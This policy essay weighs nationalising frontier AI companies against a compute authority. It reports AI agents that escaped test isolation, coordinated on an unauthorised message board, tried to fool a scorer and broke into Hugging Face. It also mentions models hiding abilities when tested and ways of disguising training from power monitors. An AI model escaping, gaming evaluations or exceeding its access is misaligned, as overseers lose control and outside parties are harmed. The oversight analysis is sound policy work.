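American companies hold 70 per cent of the world's compute in the scenario. The deal leaves out 20 of those 70 points because the chips are in small clusters, run critical applications or would be too hard to gather and secure. OpenBrain's share of American compute rises from 29 to 71 per cent, close to the jump from 30 to 75 in the third row of the table.

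The outcome is effectively a merger. The losing companies' leaders and many of their staff join OpenBrain, and a committee of executives and officials, including the president, oversees it. The committee has some internal checks. Its members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the most powerful models, which makes plotting harder. In an election year, they argue over who should get the AI's campaign advice and agree to give the two major parties equal access. But they also release a model with instructions to improve public opinion of AI, without telling the public.

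A scenario can show how one step might lead to another, but not how likely each step is. *AI 2027* says that it doesn't endorse many of the choices in either ending. By July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the organisation behind it instead wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries.

The transfer in *AI 2027* also depends on the losing companies' cooperation. According to the footnotes, their leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments for their compute. That seems optimistic, because the AI compute of the five largest American owners might cost about $900 billion to replace. Those owners are mostly cloud companies, whose shareholders would gain nothing from a seat on OpenBrain's committee. Serious lawsuits would make the transfer much slower, and the president might lose them.

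The change could also come gradually. The government might reserve a tenth of every large cluster for defence one year and a quarter the next, and no single step would look like a takeover. David Sacks made a similar argument in May 2026 about a much milder measure, a voluntary scheme for testing new models. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), he told Trump that the scheme would act as a licensing regime in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The argument is stronger for an agency that already has binding power over chips.

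A forced merger, however, would include this power from the start, since its ban on rival models would depend on it. Allocation would also be easier to reverse. The companies would keep their weights and, for a while, their staff, so a new government could restore their chips. After a merger, it would have to build competitors from nothing.

### The case that private power is worse

Some people think the greater danger is private ownership, because a few companies are already gathering enormous power and nobody elected their leaders. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AI has strong returns to scale and that its winner-take-all tendency will grow once AI starts to speed up its own development. If one company will dominate anyway, the remaining choice is whether it answers to voters or to shareholders.

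Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned that a company whose AI had automated research could get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. They accept that if power was going to concentrate anyway, a merger would add less to that concentration. But they don't think a single winner is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second company could split the revenue and still cover its costs. Competition law also discourages monopoly.

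They suggest ways to restrain a leading AI company without owning it. The government could supervise how the company trained and used its models, and require it to sell cheap access to models near the frontier. It could also make the company sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. All these measures need a government strong enough to impose them, so the fear of private power is a good argument for regulation, even if a weaker one for ownership.

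Private companies also have power over the government. Fortune reports that Trump postponed signing the order on voluntary testing after Sacks raised his objections. Nationalisation wouldn't necessarily end that influence, because companies would have strong reason to lobby an agency that allocated chips or a national AI project that awarded contracts.

The large cloud companies could already cut off many AI developers. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues saw no sign that the companies were using this power for political ends, but thought that might change. They compared the power to social media companies' control over speech. A government agency that allocated compute would give politicians a similar power.

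No company is currently alone at the frontier. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a scenario that builds on *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two rivals a month behind it, because several companies seemed to be competing closely for the lead at the start of 2026. Open-weight models are not far behind either. A forced merger would therefore create a monopoly that the market hasn't produced.

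It would also give that monopoly to the state, which already has the army, the police and the power to prosecute. A chief executive who wanted to rule a country would have to win control of these or defeat them, while a president starts with them. This makes a state monopoly more dangerous than a private one of the same size, at least while courts and elections can still restrain the companies. If one company got a year ahead of its rivals and began to ignore the law, public ownership might become the smaller risk, though cutting off the company's compute would be quicker.

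## Which would give better oversight and prevent more misuse?

A state that owned the frontier companies could see far more of what their models do than one that controlled only compute. It could read test results, watch how staff used unreleased models and look up what a suspicious customer had typed. A compute authority would see almost none of that, but it would have some view of every large cluster in the country, including those of companies the state didn't own. Under either arrangement, officials might still fail to act in time, and someone else would have to oversee how they used their powers.

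### What each controller can see

A compute authority would rely mainly on the cloud companies' records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible mechanisms, finds that the data these companies already hold cover the core indicators a regulator needs. Identity checks would also record the customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated use for the chips. But a customer that one provider turns away can split its work among several others, some of them abroad. Software that recognises training from usage records also becomes less accurate when a developer spreads a run across providers.

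Electricity use is harder to falsify. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm even when its pace drifts. In simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be doing only inference, the method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, when the meter took at least two readings a second.

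They also simulated eight ways of hiding a run, and only extreme variation in the work done in each cycle evaded the method. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. In small-scale training, the disguise also required roughly two to three and a half times as much compute for the same result. An authority that checked 500 honest data centres a day at that false-alarm rate would get a false alarm about every other day, which its inspectors could probably handle. These are simulations, however, and a regulator should want tests on real data centres before it cuts anyone off because of a meter reading.

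Even a perfect compute meter would show only that a company was training something. A government that owned the model would know what it was for, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests. It could also see how staff used the model before release, when some of the worst accidents could happen. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that in that period a thief could steal the weights, the developer's own staff could misuse the model, or the model could escape from the company's machines.

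Test results can mislead an owner too. Some models can recognise a test and might then hide an ability or behave better than in ordinary use. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

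How much a government can see also depends on what it owns. With 5 per cent of OpenAI in non-voting shares, it would learn little more than other investors do. Owning the whole company would still not let it see xAI's training runs. Only a forced merger would let it see all frontier development in the country, except any that broke the ban on rival models.

| Danger | Would a compute authority notice? | Would an owner of models notice? |
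|---|---|---|
| An unknown group trains a large model | Probably | No |
| A company trains while claiming to run inference | Often, with power meters | Only at a company it owns |
| A new model has a dangerous skill | No | Probably, if its tests look for that skill |
| A model behaves well only when tested | No | Perhaps |
| Agents escape during internal testing | No | Only if staff recognise it and report it |
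| A customer misuses a model through an account | No | Often, from its logs |
| A small group runs a stolen copy | No | No |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each step. They were supposed to stay on isolated machines, but they reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model the company had never meant to release.

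The agents had also found a way to communicate with one another, which OpenAI hadn't allowed in these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarises an investigation by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents could already produce the answers to their test, and they spent most of their effort on fooling the automatic scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to evade, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

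Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about the effect on OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's staff did not trace the attack to their own agents until 20 July, although they had had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others getting onto the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI rebuilt before it resumed testing.

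A compute authority would almost certainly have missed all of this. It would have seen a known company using its chips for research. Even if each of the 1,200 agents had ten H100 chips to itself, which is a generous assumption, together they would have used 12,000 chips, or 0.7 per cent of the about 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A training threshold wouldn't have helped either, because the attack took place during testing. The authority might have licensed the earlier training, but a count of FLOP would not have shown that the model was learning to probe its surroundings for ways to cheat.

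The authority could still have made the attack less likely through its licence conditions. It could have required companies to report any escape within a day. Such a rule would have applied from late May, about six weeks before the break-in. But the rule would have depended on OpenAI's staff understanding what they had seen, and the people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board.

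An automatic shutdown would depend less on people's judgement. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run. California has since sued OpenAI over these incidents, alleging that it detected the September escape within minutes but the run continued for two more hours because nothing stopped it automatically. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested the allegations. A compute authority could require every large cluster to have an automatic shutdown and could test it on site, without knowing anything about the models.

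A state that owned OpenAI would have had the right to read every log and message, but OpenAI's executives had that right too, and it didn't help them. Government-appointed directors would have been even further removed from the message board. Still, the company's files contained clues that only an insider could have used. During one training run, agents had earned rewards for getting round their tools, which can reinforce the habit. OpenAI had also given its agents an unusually large amount of computing time and a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198.

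A state owner with its own experts might have questioned that test before it began. It could also have made staff report the May escapes to a separate risk office with the power to halt testing. OpenAI could have done both under its existing owners, so the case is a stronger argument for better internal rules than for a change of ownership. OpenAI was not the only company with this problem. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents escaped, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

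California's complaint mentions alleged incidents involving Australian government websites, and state ownership could have made their consequences worse. Australia can treat a private company's stray AI agents as an accident, but if the agents had come from a federal AI project, Australian officials would have had reason to ask whether the US government had sent them.

### Stolen and published models

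The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including login credentials. A foreign intelligence service with that access would look for model weights.

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson explain why a single national project might protect its weights better than several companies could. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could also use the government's best defences and spend more than any one company. But it would be a more valuable target, so stronger attackers would go after it, and they might start before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the companies it replaced, spies would also have more employees and buildings to target.

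Suppose that each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

A merged project with a 10 per cent risk would be much safer. But if the extra attention raised its risk above 41 per cent, the country would be worse off. The real break-even point is probably lower, because a spy agency that can defeat one company's security can often defeat another's in the same way. The five risks then overlap, so the merger removes less of the danger.

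Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to keep weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would want the weights more. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government help. But the government could give that help to private companies, or make strong security a condition of using large clusters. A compute authority could enforce that condition fairly easily, since a model has to be on chips in a data centre to run.

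No policy can recall stolen model weights. Control of compute would do little to stop a terrorist who needs only one copy of the model for help with a pathogen, but a chip shortage would hold back a government that wanted to run thousands of agents to search foreign networks for weaknesses.

The November 2026 rule on chips abroad would still allow some use of a stolen model. Without a licence, Chinese customers can use computing power equal to about 750 H100s at a foreign data centre. If each copy of the model needed 36 chips, that would be enough to run 20 copies, each able to work on many tasks at once.

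Published weights are equally hard to control, and nobody has to steal them. OpenAI warned in August that other developers' models, including open-weight ones, would soon match the abilities behind the July attack. If those models were still about four months behind the frontier, they would have matched those abilities by around November, although the gap may be longer for hacking than for other skills. A government that owned every American frontier company could stop them from publishing weights, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from doing so.

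Owning the models has a clearer advantage when someone misuses one through an ordinary account. The company that runs the model can refuse a request, close the account and look for similar behaviour among its other users. A compute authority would see only the company's total inference load, which one criminal's questions would not visibly change. But private companies already do this kind of monitoring, so nationalising the models would mainly change who decides what counts as misuse.

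### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that owned a frontier company would have to judge the safety of its own products, and it might lose money if it judged them strictly, which would put pressure on even an honest regulator. If a safety regulator delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by a tenth from its March level, the public fund in Senator Sanders's bill would lose about $43 billion, and the payments to voters might shrink.

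A state project with no shareholders would have a different reason to cut corners. Its leaders would probably have won their budget by promising to stay ahead of China, and a regulator who stopped a training run would put that promise at risk.

The United States has had this problem with nuclear energy. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the agency largely because the two jobs conflicted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation, can refuse to license a power station. The government's own nuclear weapons sites have a weaker watchdog, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, the Energy Department must let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them.

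Public ownership doesn't have to lead to weak regulation. The Tennessee Valley Authority is a federal corporation, yet it needs licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for its reactors, and the commission has fined it. A public AI laboratory that sold ordinary services could work under a similar regulator. A laboratory that built secret military systems would be more like the weapons sites, and its managers would probably ask for the same treatment.

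A compute authority that only licensed other people's chips would have less of a conflict of interest. If it also owned data centres and depended on the rent, the frontier companies would be its best customers, and it would lose income whenever it cut one of them off.

### Secrecy

The public knows a lot about the Hugging Face attack because several organisations were free to talk about it. Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew who was responsible. METR and Redwood published 91 pages on it after OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, although OpenAI asked them to study only the week from 7 to 13 July. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and California's attorney general sued it in November. OpenAI replies in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that it has investigated openly and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company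 has identified.

Much less of this would have happened if OpenAI had been a federal project working on classified models. Outside researchers would have needed security clearances. States generally can't regulate federal operations or sue a federal agency without its consent. Hugging Face could still have announced that someone had broken in, but the government might have classified the explanation.

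Secrecy also makes it harder for courts to examine the government's account. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it would reveal military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about secret equipment. The government could withhold evidence in the same way from a family harmed by a classified AI system.

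Congress and the press can also be slow to learn what a secret programme does. From 2006 a secret court let the National Security Agency collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Some members of Congress knew, but most of the public learned of it only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden gave documents to journalists. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised collection on that scale.

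Owning an AI company would make it easier for the government to run a programme like that. It would not need to request users' conversations from a company that might challenge the request in court. It could also use the models to search other records, for example to identify protesters for prosecution. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could itself have lifted the company's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A compute authority could reserve chips for a surveillance system but would still need someone to supply the model.

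Supporters of public ownership can fairly reply that private companies also keep secrets and have fewer duties to reveal them. In *The CEO and the Spy*, Higdon argues that leaving AI to commercial companies protects it from public oversight and democratic accountability. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators about more than 80. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack also leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

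A federal agency would have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't apply to private companies. Inspectors general could demand its records, and the Government Accountability Office could examine its spending. Congress could cut its budget, and voters could replace the president who ran it. The new Democratic majority in January 2027 could question its officials even though a Republican president had appointed them.

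These duties are weakest for secret work, which would probably include the most powerful models. The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified records, and inspectors general can leave sensitive material out of their public reports. Voters can't punish a failure they don't know about. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted responsibility five days after Hugging Face's announcement and published its full report about five weeks later. By late September it had notified dozens of organisations that its models might have affected, including some that run government websites, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The company was under pressure from a victim, the press and state prosecutors, and a classified project would have faced much less pressure from them.

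The case for public ownership is stronger for the civilian laboratory that Schneier and Sanders want. If it stayed out of military work, it could be more open than any of today's frontier companies, because it would have few trade secrets to protect.

### Safeguards for a state project and for a compute authority

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards for a centralised project, based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She wrote them for an organisation that builds models, but several would also suit an agency that controls chips.

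| Safeguard | In a centralised project | In a compute authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report dangers on a schedule and can object safely | Suitable, with reports from licensed companies as well |
| Emergency pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run | Suitable for enforcing a pause, less so for deciding when one is needed |
| Expert board | Members approve new training runs and internal uses | Suitable for the largest allocations |
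| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check the rules while a separate team estimates the risk | Audit is suitable, but risk estimates need access to models |
| Crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals and plans for theft or a coup | Partly suitable, since it could track foreign chips and power use |
| Verification research | A laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey a treaty | Very suitable |
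| Limits on automated research | The board decides how far AI may speed up its own development | Mostly unsuitable, beyond limiting the chips |

Staff would have to report every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever effective compute grew by a set multiple. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's safety rules required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A compute authority could check much of this growth itself because it would know how many chips each company had, but it would miss gains from better algorithms.

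She would also set up an emergency channel like the one that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. At OpenAI, more than three weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the discovery of 20 July, but a faster channel would not have shortened that delay, because the staff on call didn't think they had an emergency to report.

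The right to pause has the same weakness, because it depends on staff choosing to use it. Under the proposal, a junior researcher could have a training run stopped at once. The officer who carried out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Senior staff would have to approve any pause of more than about an hour, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do. But OpenAI's on-call staff could already have stopped the testing after the alert in June and chose not to. The right would work better with a list of events, such as unexpected internet access, that required a pause whatever the staff thought.

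The board would vote before and after the main training run, before staff used the model, and before the model got access to new systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so her rules would probably lead to long pauses.

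A compute authority could use the first of those votes with little change, because a company would need its permission for a large training run anyway. The later steps take place on chips the company already has. The authority could demand a safety case for each step, but to judge one it would need experts who could examine the model, and it would then be regulating models as well as chips.

Auditors would suit either body. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who examined American spending on rebuilding Afghanistan. This inspector would need stronger protection than existing inspectors general have, since President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. Whistleblowers would need more protection too. Current law covers contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to prove for a model that hasn't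 yet hurt anyone. One proposal she cites would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

Verification research fits a compute authority best. Tools for detecting training runs are less sensitive than the models, so Hastings-Woodhouse would put this research in a national laboratory outside the main project, where staff would need less strict clearances and could work with other countries. Such a programme could develop power meters like those Kimpson and his colleagues simulated. A compute authority could use the meters every day, whereas a state project would need them mainly if it wanted an agreement with China to slow down.

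## What would each do to competition, racing and innovation?

A merger would end the commercial race between American AI companies. Control of compute would leave them competing but could change what they compete over. A merger would probably also make the race with China worse, though the evidence on that is thin. Either policy could slow innovation, which critics consider a serious drawback and some supporters consider the aim.

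### Racing between companies

Safety work takes time, and competitors can use that time to catch up. A company that is a month ahead and spends three extra months on tests finishes two months behind. Companies that want to be responsible also disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

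Rivalry can also raise standards. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. Similarly, in September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By November OpenAI had what Zvi Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators" in his newsletter *AI #195*. But rivalry raises standards only where customers or officials can tell which products are safer, and few customers can.

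The pressure for speed still seems stronger. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. By November, when Anthropic sold its shares to the public, Zvi could list new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The call may still have been sincere, because a company that slows down alone mostly just loses customers to the others.

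A merger would remove that problem within the United States, although teams inside the project might still race one another. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could feasibly achieve much of the same result while leaving the companies separate.

A cap on compute would slow the race without ending it. Suppose a company quadruples its chips every year, as OpenAI roughly did through 2025, while its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective compute, the product of the two, grows twelvefold a year. If the government froze its stock of chips, its effective compute would still grow threefold a year from better algorithms.

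4 × 3 = 12 times a year without the freeze

1 × 3 = 3 times a year with it

Effective compute would then double about every 7.6 months instead of every 3.3. The real slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Companies could no longer win by buying more hardware, so they would compete harder for researchers and guard their discoveries more closely.

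Equal shares of compute would stop any company from pulling ahead by outspending the rest. They could also make pausing less damaging. Currently, a company that delays a model loses revenue, and with it some of its ability to rent chips. A guaranteed share would still be there when the company resumed, as long as the agency hadn't given the idle chips to someone else. If the agency instead gave more compute to whichever company had the best recent test results, it would speed up the race.

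### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known argument for a state-led project is about China. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the government to work with companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing, rather than seize anything. This might be a joint venture that included the cloud companies, so the project would have controlled compute as well as models.

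He argued for this partly because he doubted that any private company could keep out Chinese spies. He also thought a chief executive should not command superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, any more than nuclear weapons. And he wanted someone able to use up some of America's lead for the sake of safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months when test results looked ambiguous. He thought competing companies would struggle to agree on that, and that ordinary regulation was too slow for a situation that changed every week. He expected civilian products to follow once the danger had passed, as Boeing's 707 airliner followed its bombers.

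*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) took the security argument further, claiming that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier company. It also conceded that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

By late 2026, Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts had held up much better than his political ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts in May and found most of the technical ones correct or on track. But the companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't spent trillions, and the government hadn't used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Aschenbrenner had expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking into critical systems on its own, to change minds in Washington. The Hugging Face attack in July was at least close to that, yet in October Trump ruled out nationalising the frontier companies. The forecast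 runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true.

Cheng and Katzke's rival forecast of gradual soft nationalisation has been more accurate so far. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives one reason a single government project may never happen. If AI turns out to be a general input to thousands of products, the government can keep its own uses secret without controlling the whole industry, as it does with most military technology.

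The lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use may also be small. If the four-month lag of open-weight models is a fair measure of China's position, one three-month delay would use up most of that lead. American labs may have more advanced models they haven't released, but Chinese labs may too.

### What pooled compute would gain

A merger could lengthen that lead by putting more chips behind one model. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that pooling American compute would give the largest project four to five times what it would otherwise have. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so this would bring the next generation forward by about a year.

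The effect would be larger with new spending as well. At its peak, the Apollo programme took about 0.8 per cent of American national income, equivalent to $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho calculate that a project with roughly that much money could finish a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest known when they wrote. The run would need about 27 million H100 equivalents and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They add that companies normally do trial runs before such a jump, which take time. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of chips.

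Hadshar and Davidson explain why the United States might not keep the whole gain from pooling compute. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas, and China might pool its own compute in response. If pooling added 12 months to the American lead, but bureaucracy removed four and China's response removed six, the lead would grow by two months. It could shrink if China merged its companies more efficiently than the United States did.

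A longer lead should make it easier to slow down later, though perhaps not if the project was justified to the public as a way to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race, but they are very unsure.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke, who co-wrote the soft nationalisation forecast, and Gideon Futerman make a stronger argument against a state-led race in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They start from two assumptions that racers usually make: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

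On those assumptions, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid that risk only if China didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win itself. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race. Hiding the project would be nearly impossible, given the size of the data centres. And if China expected to win, the race would be too close for the United States to give up any lead for the sake of safety.

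If China could steal the research, the project would give the United States little lasting advantage, but if the research were secure, China would have more reason to attack. Even the winner would have to control a system that had improved extremely fast, and the public would have to control whoever commanded it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone scores 2, and the one it leaves behind scores nothing. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, holding back is the better choice when

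10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9.

A country would therefore need only about 11 per cent confidence in its rival, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections need not be close to perfect. But the result depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, the country would need 50 per cent confidence. If it were 12, racing would always be better and the prisoner's dilemma would return. A president who believed that America could win and then control superintelligence would see the game that way. Trump's declaration, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" suggests that he might see it that way too.

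Rendall and colleagues also fear a race but doubt that a preventive war is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless data centres. They think war could become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

They also question whether China is racing at all. In public, at least, China doesn't obviously talk or act as though it wants to reach superintelligence first. The United States has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a country in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could start one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

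### Would control of compute provoke less?

The effect on racing depends on how the government uses its control. If Washington limited its own companies' training runs, China would have less to fear and could check part of its compliance with those limits by satellite. Governments often refuse arms inspections because inspectors may learn about other weapons too. Katzke and Futerman think this would be a smaller problem for superintelligence if countries kept their largest training clusters apart from the chips that run military systems. A compute authority would already have registers and power readings to show inspectors, while a merged project with secret military models would have much more to hide.

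However, if Washington used its control of chips to give most of them to one company, China would see much the same threat as it would in a merger. The November rule on data centres abroad differs from both because it targets Chinese customers.

No country has merged its frontier AI companies or capped training nationally, so the evidence is indirect. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments because players in a game risk nothing. Four years of American chip controls haven't led to war, but China's reported instructions against buying certain Nvidia chips could help it build its own chip industry, which would make American controls less effective. Because algorithms keep improving, a limit on compute may also work only temporarily, as Rendall and colleagues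 expect.

### Political choices and slower progress

The main economic objection applies to both policies. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute argues that companies discover what works by trying different things, and that government control would replace much of this experimentation with officials' choices. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. He also expects political interference, noting that the administration has used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open.

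Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996. A government that had chosen its champions early might have invested in Yahoo or MySpace. They also fear that officials buying AI would favour a company the government partly owned, which would hurt smaller competitors.

An allocation agency could make similar mistakes with chips. Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform the board that controlled American airlines' routes and fares. Kahn decided that the board protected existing airlines so thoroughly that it was best to abolish it. A compute agency that dealt with the same five companies for years might come to protect them too, especially if it based each company's share on the previous year's use. Politics would influence who could build at all under allocation, whereas under public ownership it would influence what companies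 built.

One reply is that little open competition is left to protect. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) presents the case made by the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who note that a handful of companies already build the systems on which whole economies may soon run. A Vanderbilt paper in favour of public AI also argues that companies with little competition fail to innovate. In *The national security case for public AI*, a critique of that paper, Lockwood responds that AI is one of the most fiercely competitive races private industry has ever seen.

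Lockwood seems right about frontier models, since a few companies can compete hard and these do. The reply is stronger for compute, because TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking.

The other reply is that slower progress would be welcome. Khanna thinks nationalising the frontier companies might make AI safer but would very likely make it slower and less capable, which he treats as a drawback. Many Americans might accept slower progress. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if those rules slow development.

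People who want AI development to slow down may not want the kind of slowdown that nationalisation would bring. A bureaucratic merger, or the loss of staff after a takeover, would delay medical research and safety work along with everything else. A cap on large training runs could slow the development of frontier models while leaving chips available to run existing ones.

Some Democrats favour blunter measures that involve no public ownership. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary, describes two bills. One would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, generally those above 20 megawatts, until Congress passed a list of other laws. The other would pause all work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had issued safety rules. The data-centre bill would hurt competition, because companies with large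 sites could keep using them while newcomers couldn't build any.

### Chips and prices for everyone else

Most people affected by these policies will never train a frontier model. Some just want a cheap chatbot, while small companies and universities may need chips, access to someone else's model, or both.

| Policy | Largest training runs | Ordinary users | Small companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the frontier companies | Larger, once the merger is complete | One domestic seller, with prices set by policy | One domestic supplier of frontier models |
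| Cap compute for training | Smaller | Probably cheaper use of current models at first, but slower improvements | A smaller gap between them and the leaders |
| Give frontier companies equal shares | Limited by each company's share | Several competing sellers | Several suppliers, but newcomers need a share |
| Reserve some chips for public uses | Slightly smaller | Little change if the reserve is small | Cheaper chips for those who qualify |

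A modest reserve would affect prices only briefly. If an agency set aside a tenth of AI compute while total capacity kept doubling every seven months, other users would have as much as before in about a month. If it set aside half, recovery would take seven months. A cap on training might make chatbots cheaper at first by freeing chips for inference, though companies might then build fewer data centres.

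After a merger, the government could charge whatever it liked. Schneier and Sanders want public agencies to provide AI as a public good, and such an agency could keep prices low for people who now can't afford the best models. Its chips would still be limited, so a free service would need queues or daily limits. A military project might offer the public very little. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected companies to pursue civilian uses only after the initial danger had passed.

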